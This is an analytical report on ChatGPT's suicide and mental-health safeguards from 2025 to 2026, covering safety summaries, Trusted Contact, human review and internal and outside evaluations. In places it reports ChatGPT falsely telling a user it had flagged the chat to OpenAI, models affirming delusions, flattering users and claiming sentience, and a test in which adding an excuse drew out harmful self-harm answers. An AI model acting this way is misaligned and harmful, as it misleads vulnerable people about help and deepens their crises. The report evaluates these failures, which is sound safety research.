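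In August 2025, OpenAI said it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. ChatGPT already had a memory feature, and in October Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, told Platformer that memory could improve responses by adding context from past conversations. But OpenAI had built the feature mainly to personalize answers, so it might not keep details that mattered for safety.

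OpenAI's later solution was "safety summaries", which it described on May 14, 2026. These are short, factual notes about parts of a user's history that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the example above, a note about Monday's message could lead ChatGPT to ask about the letter before helping to write it.

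The notes are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time, but did not say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much history to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. These choices are difficult because a suicidal person may not mention his intentions again for weeks, while someone who has recovered may not want ChatGPT to keep treating him as a danger to himself.

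OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use context better within a single conversation. It tested both changes on deliberately difficult conversations in which the risk became clear only over time, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. The company reported how much the scores improved, but not the scores themselves. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, a score that rose by 50 percent, for example, must have started at 67 percent or lower.

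| Test | Reported improvement in safe responses | Highest possible earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

The last column treats each improvement as a relative increase. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier scores were even lower. Either way, before the update, the model failed in at least about a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate of more than 95 percent, unless the new tests were much harder or defined a safe answer more strictly.

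The room for improvement in these scores suggests that the August problem was still far from solved in early 2026, but the scores don't show how often ChatGPT failed in January. OpenAI chose difficult cases, and it ran the tests with several conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was not yet the default model when Altman posted. It did not name the model it used for the long conversations.

OpenAI also graded the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score is less reassuring, because a summary that wrongly records a suicidal remark could affect ChatGPT's answers in several later conversations. An average also doesn't show whether the errors were mostly small or occasionally serious.

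The company found that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. If that result holds up in real use, safety summaries are a safeguard that has little downside for most people.

However, they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They might not help the man who feared the aircraft, since he mentioned none of these. A person whose delusions develop over ten separate chats could still seem less ill in each chat than in all ten read together.

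### Contacting someone who could help

OpenAI's August 2025 post described two ideas for involving a friend or relative. The simpler one was a button to message or call a saved contact, with suggested wording to make the conversation less daunting to start. The other would let users opt in to having ChatGPT contact someone for them in severe cases.

A week later, OpenAI included trusted contacts in a preview of its plans for the next 120 days. It promised "a focused effort" to launch as many of the planned improvements as possible that year, Axios reported. In October, Heidecke still described the work on making it easier to message an emergency contact as "exploratory". The 120 days ended on December 31 without the feature, though OpenAI had not firmly promised to launch it by then. On February 27, 2026, the company said the feature was coming "soon".

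It began rolling out on May 7, more than eight months after OpenAI first raised the idea and three and a half months after Altman's post. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An adult user nominates one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. The nominee receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. If the nominee declines, the user can choose someone else.
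3. If OpenAI's software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT warns him that it may notify his contact. It also encourages him to get in touch himself and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a brief notice by email, text message or in the app.

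The contact receives a notice that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, with a request to check in and a link to expert advice on handling such a conversation. The notice leaves out the user's messages. This protects his privacy, but the contact may have to decide how urgent the situation is with very little information.

Human review of these cases should prevent many false alarms, which could frighten a relative or embarrass the user, but it takes time. OpenAI aims to complete it in under an hour. Trusted Contact builds on the alerts for parents. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that outside testers later found those alerts unreliable.

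The larger limitation is that users have to set up the feature in advance. Unlike the protections adults had in January, this one requires a person to expect a crisis, choose someone and wait for that person to accept. Many of the people most at risk may be too isolated to have an obvious person to choose, or may be confiding in ChatGPT because they don't want anyone they know to find out. Nobody can know, for example, whether Sophie Rottenberg would have nominated one of her parents.

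Warning users first is defensible because it lets them make the phone call themselves, and they might feel betrayed if a friend rang unexpectedly. But they can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI did not explain whether doing so would stop a notice that reviewers were already considering.

Like safety summaries, Trusted Contact does little for someone who is delusional but not suicidal. It would have been more useful to Joshua Enneking, who allegedly told ChatGPT his specific plans, but only if he had nominated a contact beforehand.

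In August 2025, OpenAI had discussed two other ways for people to reach human help: one-click access to emergency services, and a network of licensed therapists they could contact through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute. The company said the network would take time and careful work. OpenAI did not include it when listing ChatGPT's safeguards alongside Trusted Contact in May 2026.

### The people who read the conversations

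Under OpenAI's policy, human reviewers were not supposed to see the conversations of adults who planned to hurt only themselves, however explicitly they described their plans.

ChatGPT did not always describe this system accurately. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read all of Brooks's chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Such a false assurance may be worse than an honest refusal, because someone who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere.

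According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the reviewers were also a "tiny group" that had to trawl through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. A woman the investigation calls Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

A rough calculation makes the complaint believable. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates imply that at least a million messages a week contained some indicator of suicidal thoughts or intent. A reviewer who spent one minute on each message would read 2,400 in a 40-hour week, so reading a million would take more than 400 reviewers. Software can discard most of the messages first, but understanding a long conversation takes more than a minute.

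Trusted Contact adds to this work because a person has to approve every notice. If 1 percent of the 1.2 million users who showed possible suicidal planning or intent each week had a contact and triggered a review, the team would assess 12,000 cases a week, or about 70 an hour around the clock. The 1 percent is only an assumption, but a small team could not meet a one-hour target at that rate. As more people used the feature, OpenAI would need to hire more reviewers or let the software filter out more cases and accept that it would miss some.

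Even when employees examine a case, they may decide not to act. On February 10, three weeks after Altman's post, a shooting in Canada killed eight people and wounded at least 25. OpenAI employees had earlier debated whether to alert the police about the 18-year-old suspect. The Decoder reported that the company's rules required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" for such an alert, and that OpenAI contacted the police only after learning of the attack.

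That case involved violence, not suicide, and a threat is easier to recognize after someone has carried it out. Alerting the police about everyone who writes something violent would expose many harmless people to investigation. But the case shows that more reviewers alone would not have been enough. OpenAI also had to decide how much evidence should justify contacting someone. In January, it had no outside contact to notify about an adult at risk of suicide.

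### Who could still choose GPT-4o?

GPT-4o was still available on January 20, but only to paying users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that OpenAI had brought it back for them after strong objections from users, some of whom had grown attached to it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) confirms that only paid subscribers could use the model selection menu at the time.

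On January 29, nine days after Altman's post, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could have meant several hundred thousand people a day.

They were probably not a typical sample either. According to OpenAI, the subscribers who had asked for GPT-4o back wanted more time to move creative work to a newer model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. A novelist might choose GPT-4o to have more time to move their work, while a lonely person might choose it for its warmth and be more likely to talk to it for hours.

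The choice of model could matter greatly in a long conversation. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested chatbots in simulated conversations that became progressively more delusional. The Pulitzer Center investigation reported that GPT-4o was consistently dangerous, while GPT-5.2 became safer as it received more context. So a subscriber in January could switch from a model that handled such conversations well to one that handled them badly, unless routing recognized his messages as sensitive.

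OpenAI attributed the February 13 withdrawal of GPT-4o to low use and to improvements in the personality of its newer models, not to safety. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could still use GPT-4o within custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, and outside developers could still build products on it afterward.

OpenAI moved existing GPT-4o conversations to newer models. Someone who had spent months in one of those conversations could continue it with a model that had better safety training, but the new model would have to respond to a history that GPT-4o had helped write.

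## How well did the safeguards work by OpenAI's own measurements?

By OpenAI's own measurements, ChatGPT answered people in distress much better in January 2026 than it had the previous summer. In a test on difficult conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania, the default model of August 2025 gave a forbidden answer about three times in four, while January's default did so about once in 200. But OpenAI did not publish how often real users in a crisis got a bad answer or what happened to them afterward.

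### Three measurements of the October update

After retraining GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, OpenAI published three kinds of results, which don't all use the same point of comparison.

| Subject | Flawed responses in real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Undesired answers in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Passing answers in automated tests, August's GPT-5 and then October's |
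|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65% fewer | 39% fewer (677 responses) | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (630 responses) | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (507 responses) | 50%, then 97% |

In real conversations, which OpenAI calls production traffic, the company counts a response as flawed if it does not fully comply with its guides, so a clumsy answer may count as well as a dangerous one. The figures are also relative, and OpenAI did not publish the rates of flawed responses before and after the update. A 65 percent drop could mean a fall from 20 percent of responses to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credited the drop to additional safeguards as well as to the new model.

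These figures include only conversations that OpenAI's software detects, and OpenAI compares detecting them to testing for a rare disease. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a real emergency, and software that is right 99 percent of the time scans a million conversations. It would find 99 of the 100 emergencies, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. If ChatGPT answered the harmless ones well, its overall failure rate would be low even if it failed most of the people who needed help. The false alarms would distort a before-and-after comparison far less, because they would be in both measurements.

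The clinicians' ratings are the least favorable to OpenAI of the three results, and the only one that includes GPT-4o, the model in many of the lawsuits. On the same number of mental health questions, the new model would still have given 61 undesired answers for every 100 from GPT-4o. Chance might explain some of that drop, but checking would require the percentage of GPT-4o's answers that clinicians rated undesired, which OpenAI did not publish. Assuming half of the 677 responses came from each model, the drop would be much too large to be chance if that figure were 40 percent, but chance could explain it if the figure were only 10 percent.

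OpenAI calls the clinicians' agreement of 71 to 77 percent "fair", but it would be weak if they approved most answers. Two people who each approve 80 percent of answers at random will agree 68 percent of the time, so 71 percent would be barely better than chance. Random disagreement tends to make the difference between two models look smaller, so it is a weak reason to doubt that the new model was better. OpenAI did not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer. If they did, that would be a stronger reason for doubt.

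### What the automated tests count

The automated results come from offline evaluations, tests on a fixed set of deliberately difficult conversations. In its blog post, OpenAI described the 92 percent on mental health as compliance with the behavior it wants. In the system card published the same day, it reported a nearly identical score, 0.926, for "not_unsafe", the share of responses in which an automated grader finds nothing that company policy forbids. That is a lower standard than good care, because a response could pass even if it is cold or misses what the person is really asking.

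In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi similarly criticized OpenAI's later mental health tests as purely a check on whether the model broke policy.

OpenAI built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. The rise from 27 to 92 percent therefore probably overstates the improvement in ordinary use. Failures on the mental health test fell by 89 percent, but flawed responses in real conversations fell by 65 percent, which fits this explanation.

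The grader is a language model and makes mistakes. When OpenAI examined some of GPT-5.2's failures on self-harm prompts containing images, it found that the grader had wrongly marked acceptable answers as unsafe. Checking failures finds only the mistakes that lowered a score, and OpenAI did not report a similar check of the answers that passed.

### From August to December

After October, OpenAI added both new tests to its routine checks before releasing a model. The scores below for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), and those for GPT-5.2 come from its December system card. A score of 1 means the grader found no forbidden content.

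| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.915 | 0.955 |

GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI introduced in November as a more conversational model, did worse than the version it replaced. The share of forbidden answers roughly doubled on mental health, from 5.6 to 11.7 percent, and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. OpenAI called the mental health change, a fall in score from 0.944 to 0.883, a "slight regression".

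OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would keep investigating. It also had early results from A/B tests, in which different groups of real users get different models. These suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had low confidence in both results because bad responses are rare and the groups were small. GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse on emotional reliance in the hard test but better with real users, and OpenAI had high confidence in the real-user result. A change in the hard test score therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will do better or worse in ordinary use.

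GPT-5.2 Instant, the default model when Altman posted, had the highest mental health score in the table. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.2 models "especially improve" on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. GPT-5.2 Thinking improved on all three, but GPT-5.2 Instant's emotional reliance score fell from 0.945 to 0.938.

That drop is small enough to be noise, but the comparison with October matters more. GPT-5.1 Instant has the same two scores in both cards, so the tests probably didn't change between them. If they didn't, January's default model was about four times as likely as October's to give a forbidden answer in a hard conversation about attachment.

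Some of OpenAI's scores have changed even when the model stayed the same. In October, OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5 Instant at 0.507 on emotional reliance, and about two weeks later it gave the same version 0.688. On conversations about suicidal or self-harm intent, the August version scored 0.874 and the retrained version 0.933 in the October card, but both scored 0.893 in the November card. OpenAI warned in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, that readers should generally not compare scores across cards because its policies, graders and data change over time.

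### Sending people in distress to GPT-5 Thinking

When OpenAI first planned to route people in acute distress to another model, it gave GPT-5 Thinking as an example. In November, OpenAI published a score of 0.466 for GPT-5 Thinking on the mental health test, which means that more than half of the model's answers contained something OpenAI forbids.

The plan was still an improvement for someone using the default model, which scored 0.251. It was much better for someone who was suicidal. In hard conversations about suicidal or self-harm intent, GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.959 and the August default scored 0.893. On requests for self-harm instructions, they scored 0.979 and 0.858. The early routing therefore probably gave decent protection against the kind of answers the Raine family complains of, but poor protection to someone like the man who feared the aircraft. It is unclear how much it helped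 people who had chosen GPT-4o, because neither the November nor the December card includes that model.

Some sensitive messages may have gone to a different model. In late September, Turley wrote that the router might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 designed to handle such conversations with extra care. If that GPT-5 was a separate version, OpenAI did not identify its scores in its system cards.

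OpenAI justified its October switch to GPT-5 Instant by saying that Instant "now performs just as well as GPT-5 Thinking", according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*. In the November scores, however, Instant was now twice as good as Thinking on the mental health test but still somewhat worse on suicidal intent, at 0.893 against 0.959. The change was sensible overall, though it may have made the answers to some suicidal users slightly less safe.

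### Long conversations

In October, OpenAI estimated reliability in long conversations at more than 95 percent. It based the estimate on a new set of cases, drawn from real situations, in which it expected models to fail.

The chart accompanying the estimate covers long conversations in which someone asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. If the 95 percent comes from the same test, it measures whether ChatGPT keeps withholding dangerous information, but not whether it keeps resisting a delusion or still encourages a user to talk to his family after several hundred messages. That narrow scope may partly explain why the company's May 2026 tests implied so much more room for improvement.

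OpenAI also did not explain whether the remaining 5 percent refers to conversations or to answers, which makes a large difference. Suppose it refers to answers, and a user asks for something dangerous 20 times. If each answer fails independently, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the real chance lower. But a safeguard that usually works can still fail someone who keeps testing it, as Adam Raine did.

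In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a more realistic test and also ran it on GPT-5.2 Instant. In the older tests, the model writes only the last answer in a fixed conversation. In the new test, software plays a difficult user and responds to what the model writes, and the grader checks every answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has the first results, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a second set from two months later.

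| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.2 Instant, March card | GPT-5.2 Instant, May card |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.952 | 0.992 |
| Self-harm | 0.920 | 0.976 |

These are the best figures OpenAI has published on how January's default model handled long conversations. The perfect mental health score is good news and agrees with the December result. But a perfect score can't show how rare failures are, because even 1,000 answers without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3 percent.

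The self-harm results are less comforting. GPT-5.2 Instant's answers contained forbidden content 8 percent of the time according to one card and 2.4 percent according to the other. Over ten such answers, the chance of at least one failure would be 57 percent at the higher rate and 22 percent at the lower, again assuming that failures are independent. Unless OpenAI changed the model between the two cards, the difference comes from how the failures were measured.

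Later models did not improve steadily on self-harm. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.3 Instant, which replaced January's default model in March, did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on both kinds of self-harm test. GPT-5.3 Instant's score in simulated conversations was 0.911 in the March card and 0.816 in the August one. In August, OpenAI reported a statistically significant decline for a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.901 compared with its predecessor's 0.967. Both times, the company saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm when it tried the model on real users, and it promised to investigate why these results differed from the test scores.

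### Ordinary conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published six weeks after Altman's post, contains the company's closest thing to an everyday failure rate. OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent use of GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details and had software label the answers. It estimated that 99.9946 percent of the answers did not violate its policy on mental health, compared with 99.9964 percent for self-harm and 99.9838 percent for emotional reliance.

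About 54 answers in a million broke the mental health rules, 36 broke the self-harm rules and 162 broke the rules on emotional reliance. In December, the same model had failed 8.5 percent of the hard mental health tests, more than 1,500 times its mental health failure rate in ordinary use. A score on hard cases is therefore a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

But these percentages are shares of all answers, including answers about recipes and spreadsheets. In October, OpenAI estimated that only about 100 messages in a million showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 500 showed some indicator of suicidal thoughts or intent. The 54 forbidden answers are equivalent to more than half of those 100 messages, and the 36 to about 7 percent of those 500.

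Neither ratio is a failure rate. The October estimates covered all of ChatGPT, while the later ones covered a model that many people use for work. The mental health policy also applies to isolated delusions, which the 100 messages don't include. Still, a model could score above 99.99 percent while giving forbidden answers to a large share of people in crisis.

OpenAI expected fewer forbidden answers to reach users than these figures suggest, because the figures leave out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned that biases in the estimates are sometimes significant. OpenAI did not publish an equivalent estimate for GPT-5.2 Instant, which answered most free users in January.

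### What the January scores left out

OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.2 cover typed conversations, but people also talk to ChatGPT aloud. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) includes scores for the older models behind Advanced Voice Mode. On difficult prompts from real users, the main voice model scored 0.90 on mental health and 0.89 on self-harm, and a smaller version scored 0.78 and 0.81. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to probe the models' weak points, the two models scored only 0.57 and 0.47 on mental health.

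Free users probably had the smaller version, since OpenAI gave them its replacement. OpenAI may have changed both models between January and July, and it did not design the voice tests to match the text tests. Even so, someone who spoke to ChatGPT about a delusion in January may have had weaker protection than someone who typed the same words.

Heavy users could also end up with a model that neither card includes scores for, because ChatGPT switched people to a smaller fallback model when they reached their usage limit. The fallback was GPT-5 Instant Mini until OpenAI replaced it in April 2026, and it was probably the same model in January. A lonely person who writes to ChatGPT for hours is more likely to reach the limit than someone who asks one question.

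OpenAI had no dedicated scores for teenagers until August 2026. In the first set, GPT-5.5 Instant, a model from May, scored 0.958 on self-harm but only 0.637 on eating disorders. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808 on eating disorders. These tests apply stricter rules than the adult tests do, and nobody can infer a score for GPT-5.2 from them.

### Why 5 percent of hard cases is not 5 percent of people

The 5 percent figure can't simply be applied to the 1.2 million users a week with possible suicidal plans or intent, which would give 60,000, because most of their conversations don't resemble the test. OpenAI describes its test conversations as close to a "worst case". They are typically very long, and the earlier turns already contain bad answers from older models. Many people who mention suicide to ChatGPT probably do so in much shorter conversations without earlier bad answers.

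Suppose that only one at-risk user in 100 is in a conversation as hard as the tests, and that ChatGPT fails 5 percent of those users and 0.1 percent of the others. The number who get a forbidden answer in a week is then:

1,200,000 × (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1,800

That is about a thirtieth of 60,000, and different guesses would give a very different number. OpenAI could replace the guesses with data by publishing how often ChatGPT gives forbidden answers to the people its software flags as at risk, along with the software's error rates.

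Even then, the result would measure how ChatGPT answered, not how many people were harmed. One forbidden answer might agree a little too warmly with a strange belief, while another might help someone plan a suicide. Some people would ignore either answer, and a classifier might block it before anyone saw it. An acceptable answer can also fail to help. Sophie Rottenberg died even though ChatGPT had told her to seek more help, an answer that a test like OpenAI's would probably have passed.

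## What did people outside OpenAI find?

Outside researchers found that GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in January 2026, treated a delusional user far more safely than GPT-4o did, even late in a long conversation. This supports OpenAI's own measurements. In another test, GPT-5.2 often gave harmful answers to questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Journalists and a former employee examined how OpenAI had dealt with distressed users in 2025, and their accounts are less favorable to OpenAI than most of the test results.

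### A delusional user and January's default model

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-5.2 that a team of psychologists, psychiatrists and computer scientists ran five days after OpenAI released the model. They tested how it would answer "Lee", a fictional man who believed that reality was a computer simulation. A researcher had played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant on the ordinary ChatGPT website in September 2025. In that conversation, GPT-5 Instant went along with Lee's belief, took the name Anima and claimed to be developing a consciousness.

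The team then gave the transcript to five newer or older models as if each had written ChatGPT's half, and added a new message from Lee each time. In some of these messages he wanted to stop his medication or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Each model answered 12 messages three times (with no history, with the first 50 turns and with the whole transcript) and four more with the whole transcript only, for a total of 40 answers. Human raters scored nearly all the answers for risk and safety on scales from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written each one.

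GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.12 for risk and 2.35 for safety, while GPT-4o averaged 1.51 and 0.37. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it. GPT-5.2 improved with more history, with its safety score rising from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns. When Lee wanted a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 refused to present it as true and drafted a letter asking them for help instead. The team used GPT-4o's original 2024 version, which was less sycophantic than the 2025 updates, so the test may understate how badly the model later behaved.

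Testing with single questions would have missed most of this difference. Without conversation history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's delusions as philosophy or metaphor. It answered one incoherent message by offering to let his mental categories "slip a little more", a poor response to someone with disordered thinking.

The experiment was limited to one fictional user with one main delusion, and the team collected only one answer to each message at each length. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticizes it for not making the AI itself an object of the delusion, though that seems overstated because the transcript includes a chatbot that claims to be conscious. More importantly, GPT-5.2 took over a conversation in which another model had already responded badly. The test shows that GPT-5.2 could recover from 116 bad turns, but not whether it would have drifted the same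 way if it had talked to Lee from the start. The test is a good guide to what may have happened in February, when OpenAI moved people's old GPT-4o conversations to newer models.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead, giving models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. GPT-4o attributed grand significance to something in 45.1 percent of cases, compared with 6.7 percent for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. But GPT-5.4 still offered positive affirmation 61.7 percent of the time. Models in general did worse with more history. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. GPT-5.2 improved over the course of Lee's long conversation, but these results suggest that not every model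 would.

Long conversations may be a symptom of psychological harm as well as a cause. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chats of 19 users who reported such harm, and finds that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. They did so much more often in longer conversations. These claims could keep people talking, but people who are already captivated may also talk longer and prompt chatbots to make the claims.

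### Testing GPT-5 during 2025

Most outside tests cover the earlier GPT-5, and their results depend heavily on the month of testing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half with GPT-4o and half with GPT-5. Another AI model played a user drawn to conspiracies, grandiose ideas or pseudoscience. Two research assistants and GPT-5 each graded every answer. Unusually, the team held half of the conversations on the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's additional safeguards apply, and the rest through the API, the connection that outside developers use.

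On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. The two models referred the user to help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back. It also lacked common sense, responding encouragingly when the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, while apparently still typing.

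The same team compared its API results from early October with results another project collected in August. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good in August and roughly the reverse in October, although the model's name hadn't changed. Kirgis and colleagues cite this as a reason to distrust audits of products that companies can change without notice. The reversal is also probably good news for OpenAI, because the company dates its retraining of GPT-5 Instant to October 3. If that update explains the reversal, outsiders detected the improvement without relying on OpenAI's scores.

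The MIT Media Lab, which had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of heavy users, produced a favorable result. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 fictional scenarios and tested GPT-5 and three models from other developers on each. They used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to judge whether each answer made harm more or less likely.

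GPT-5 improved the situation in 86.7 percent of its answers on average, and the next best model did so in 57.2 percent. GPT-5's rate was 91.9 percent for suicide and 95.4 percent for depression, but only 71.6 percent for addiction, including addiction to chatbots. At the first signs of trouble, 20.8 percent of its answers made matters worse, compared with 6.9 percent at the fourth stage of a crisis. This fits the experiment with Lee, in which GPT-5.2 did better once the danger was obvious.

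The test's design gives some reason to discount the high score a little. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and the users' messages, and a related model graded the answers, which may have favored GPT-5. The messages were also fixed in advance, so the simulated person got worse however good the advice was. The paper doesn't include GPT-4o. The claim that the new model had improved significantly comes from The New York Times, which reported it as a finding of the same lab.

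Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told The New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and tailored its advice to the condition. She called its recommendations "just truly beautifully done". Her one complaint was that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation, although OpenAI said it had made meaningful improvements in this area.

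*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026, was much less favorable. Researchers sent three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make and 79 similar but ordinary ones. Clinicians rated the 474 answers without knowing which version produced them. With GPT-5, the odds of a less appropriate answer were 9 times higher for psychotic statements than for ordinary ones. They were 14 times higher with GPT-4o and 43 times higher with the free version that required no account.

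These ratios alone don't give failure rates, which also depend on how often each version answered ordinary statements poorly. A ratio of 9 would mean that GPT-5 answered about 16 percent of psychotic statements poorly if it failed on 2 percent of ordinary ones, or 50 percent if it failed on 10 percent. According to JAMA Network's press release *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, the uncertainty ranges for the three versions overlapped, although GPT-5 did better than the free version in a direct comparison.

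The researchers collected the answers on August 28 and 29, 2025, five weeks before OpenAI retrained the default model. The Washington Times (2026) reported in the present tense that all versions of ChatGPT had the problem, but by then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT and replaced GPT-5 more than once. The study is good evidence about the summer of 2025 but weak evidence about January 2026. The researchers also presented each statement on its own, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT would have recognized the illness a few messages later.

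Clinicians were still finding failures toward the end of the year. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes how a psychiatrist and a psychologist played patients in conversations with the free version of ChatGPT-5, which missed clear warning signs and went along with delusional beliefs. A few role-plays can't show how often the model fails, but an experienced clinician may well imitate a patient better than a language model would.

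### Questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52, according to an article that Patient Safety Learning reproduced. For example, GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note addressed to someone's parents, which GPT-4o had refused to do. In an earlier test of ChatGPT, the group's researchers had posed as 13-year-olds (Vilcarino, 2025, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*).

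*OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (MLex, 2025) reports that the group blamed "safe completions", OpenAI's method of training a model to give a limited answer where it might once have refused. That explanation is plausible for the suicide note. But Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* went too far in calling GPT-5 worse "in the way that matters most". Eleven answers out of 120 is a modest difference, and the prompts were single requests for content, so they don't show how either model treats someone who has been talking about suicide for weeks.

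*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same kind of prompts on three OpenAI models, including the GPT-5.2 generation in use in January. It also tested them with an excuse added, "This is for a presentation." The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer, with the results for the excuse in brackets.

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
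| Suicide and self-harm | 12% (13%) | 44% (54%) | 29% (23%) |
| Eating disorders | 18% (34%) | 58% (83%) | 54% (52%) |
| Drugs and other substances | 31% (45%) | 54% (69%) | 45% (43%) |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on every subject, but worse than GPT-5 in five of the six comparisons. Adding the excuse to the questions made GPT-5.1's answers much more harmful, but left GPT-5.2's about as safe or slightly safer, which is what OpenAI had hoped for from safe completions. GPT-5.2's problem in this test was that it answered too many of the questions that came without an excuse.

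It also suggested a way to continue the conversation in 90 percent of its answers about suicide and self-harm, compared with 20 percent for GPT-5. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had made a similar complaint about GPT-5, which encouraged further conversation 99 percent of the time in the center's test. An invitation to keep talking can be kind to a person in distress, but after a harmful answer it is more likely to lead to another one.

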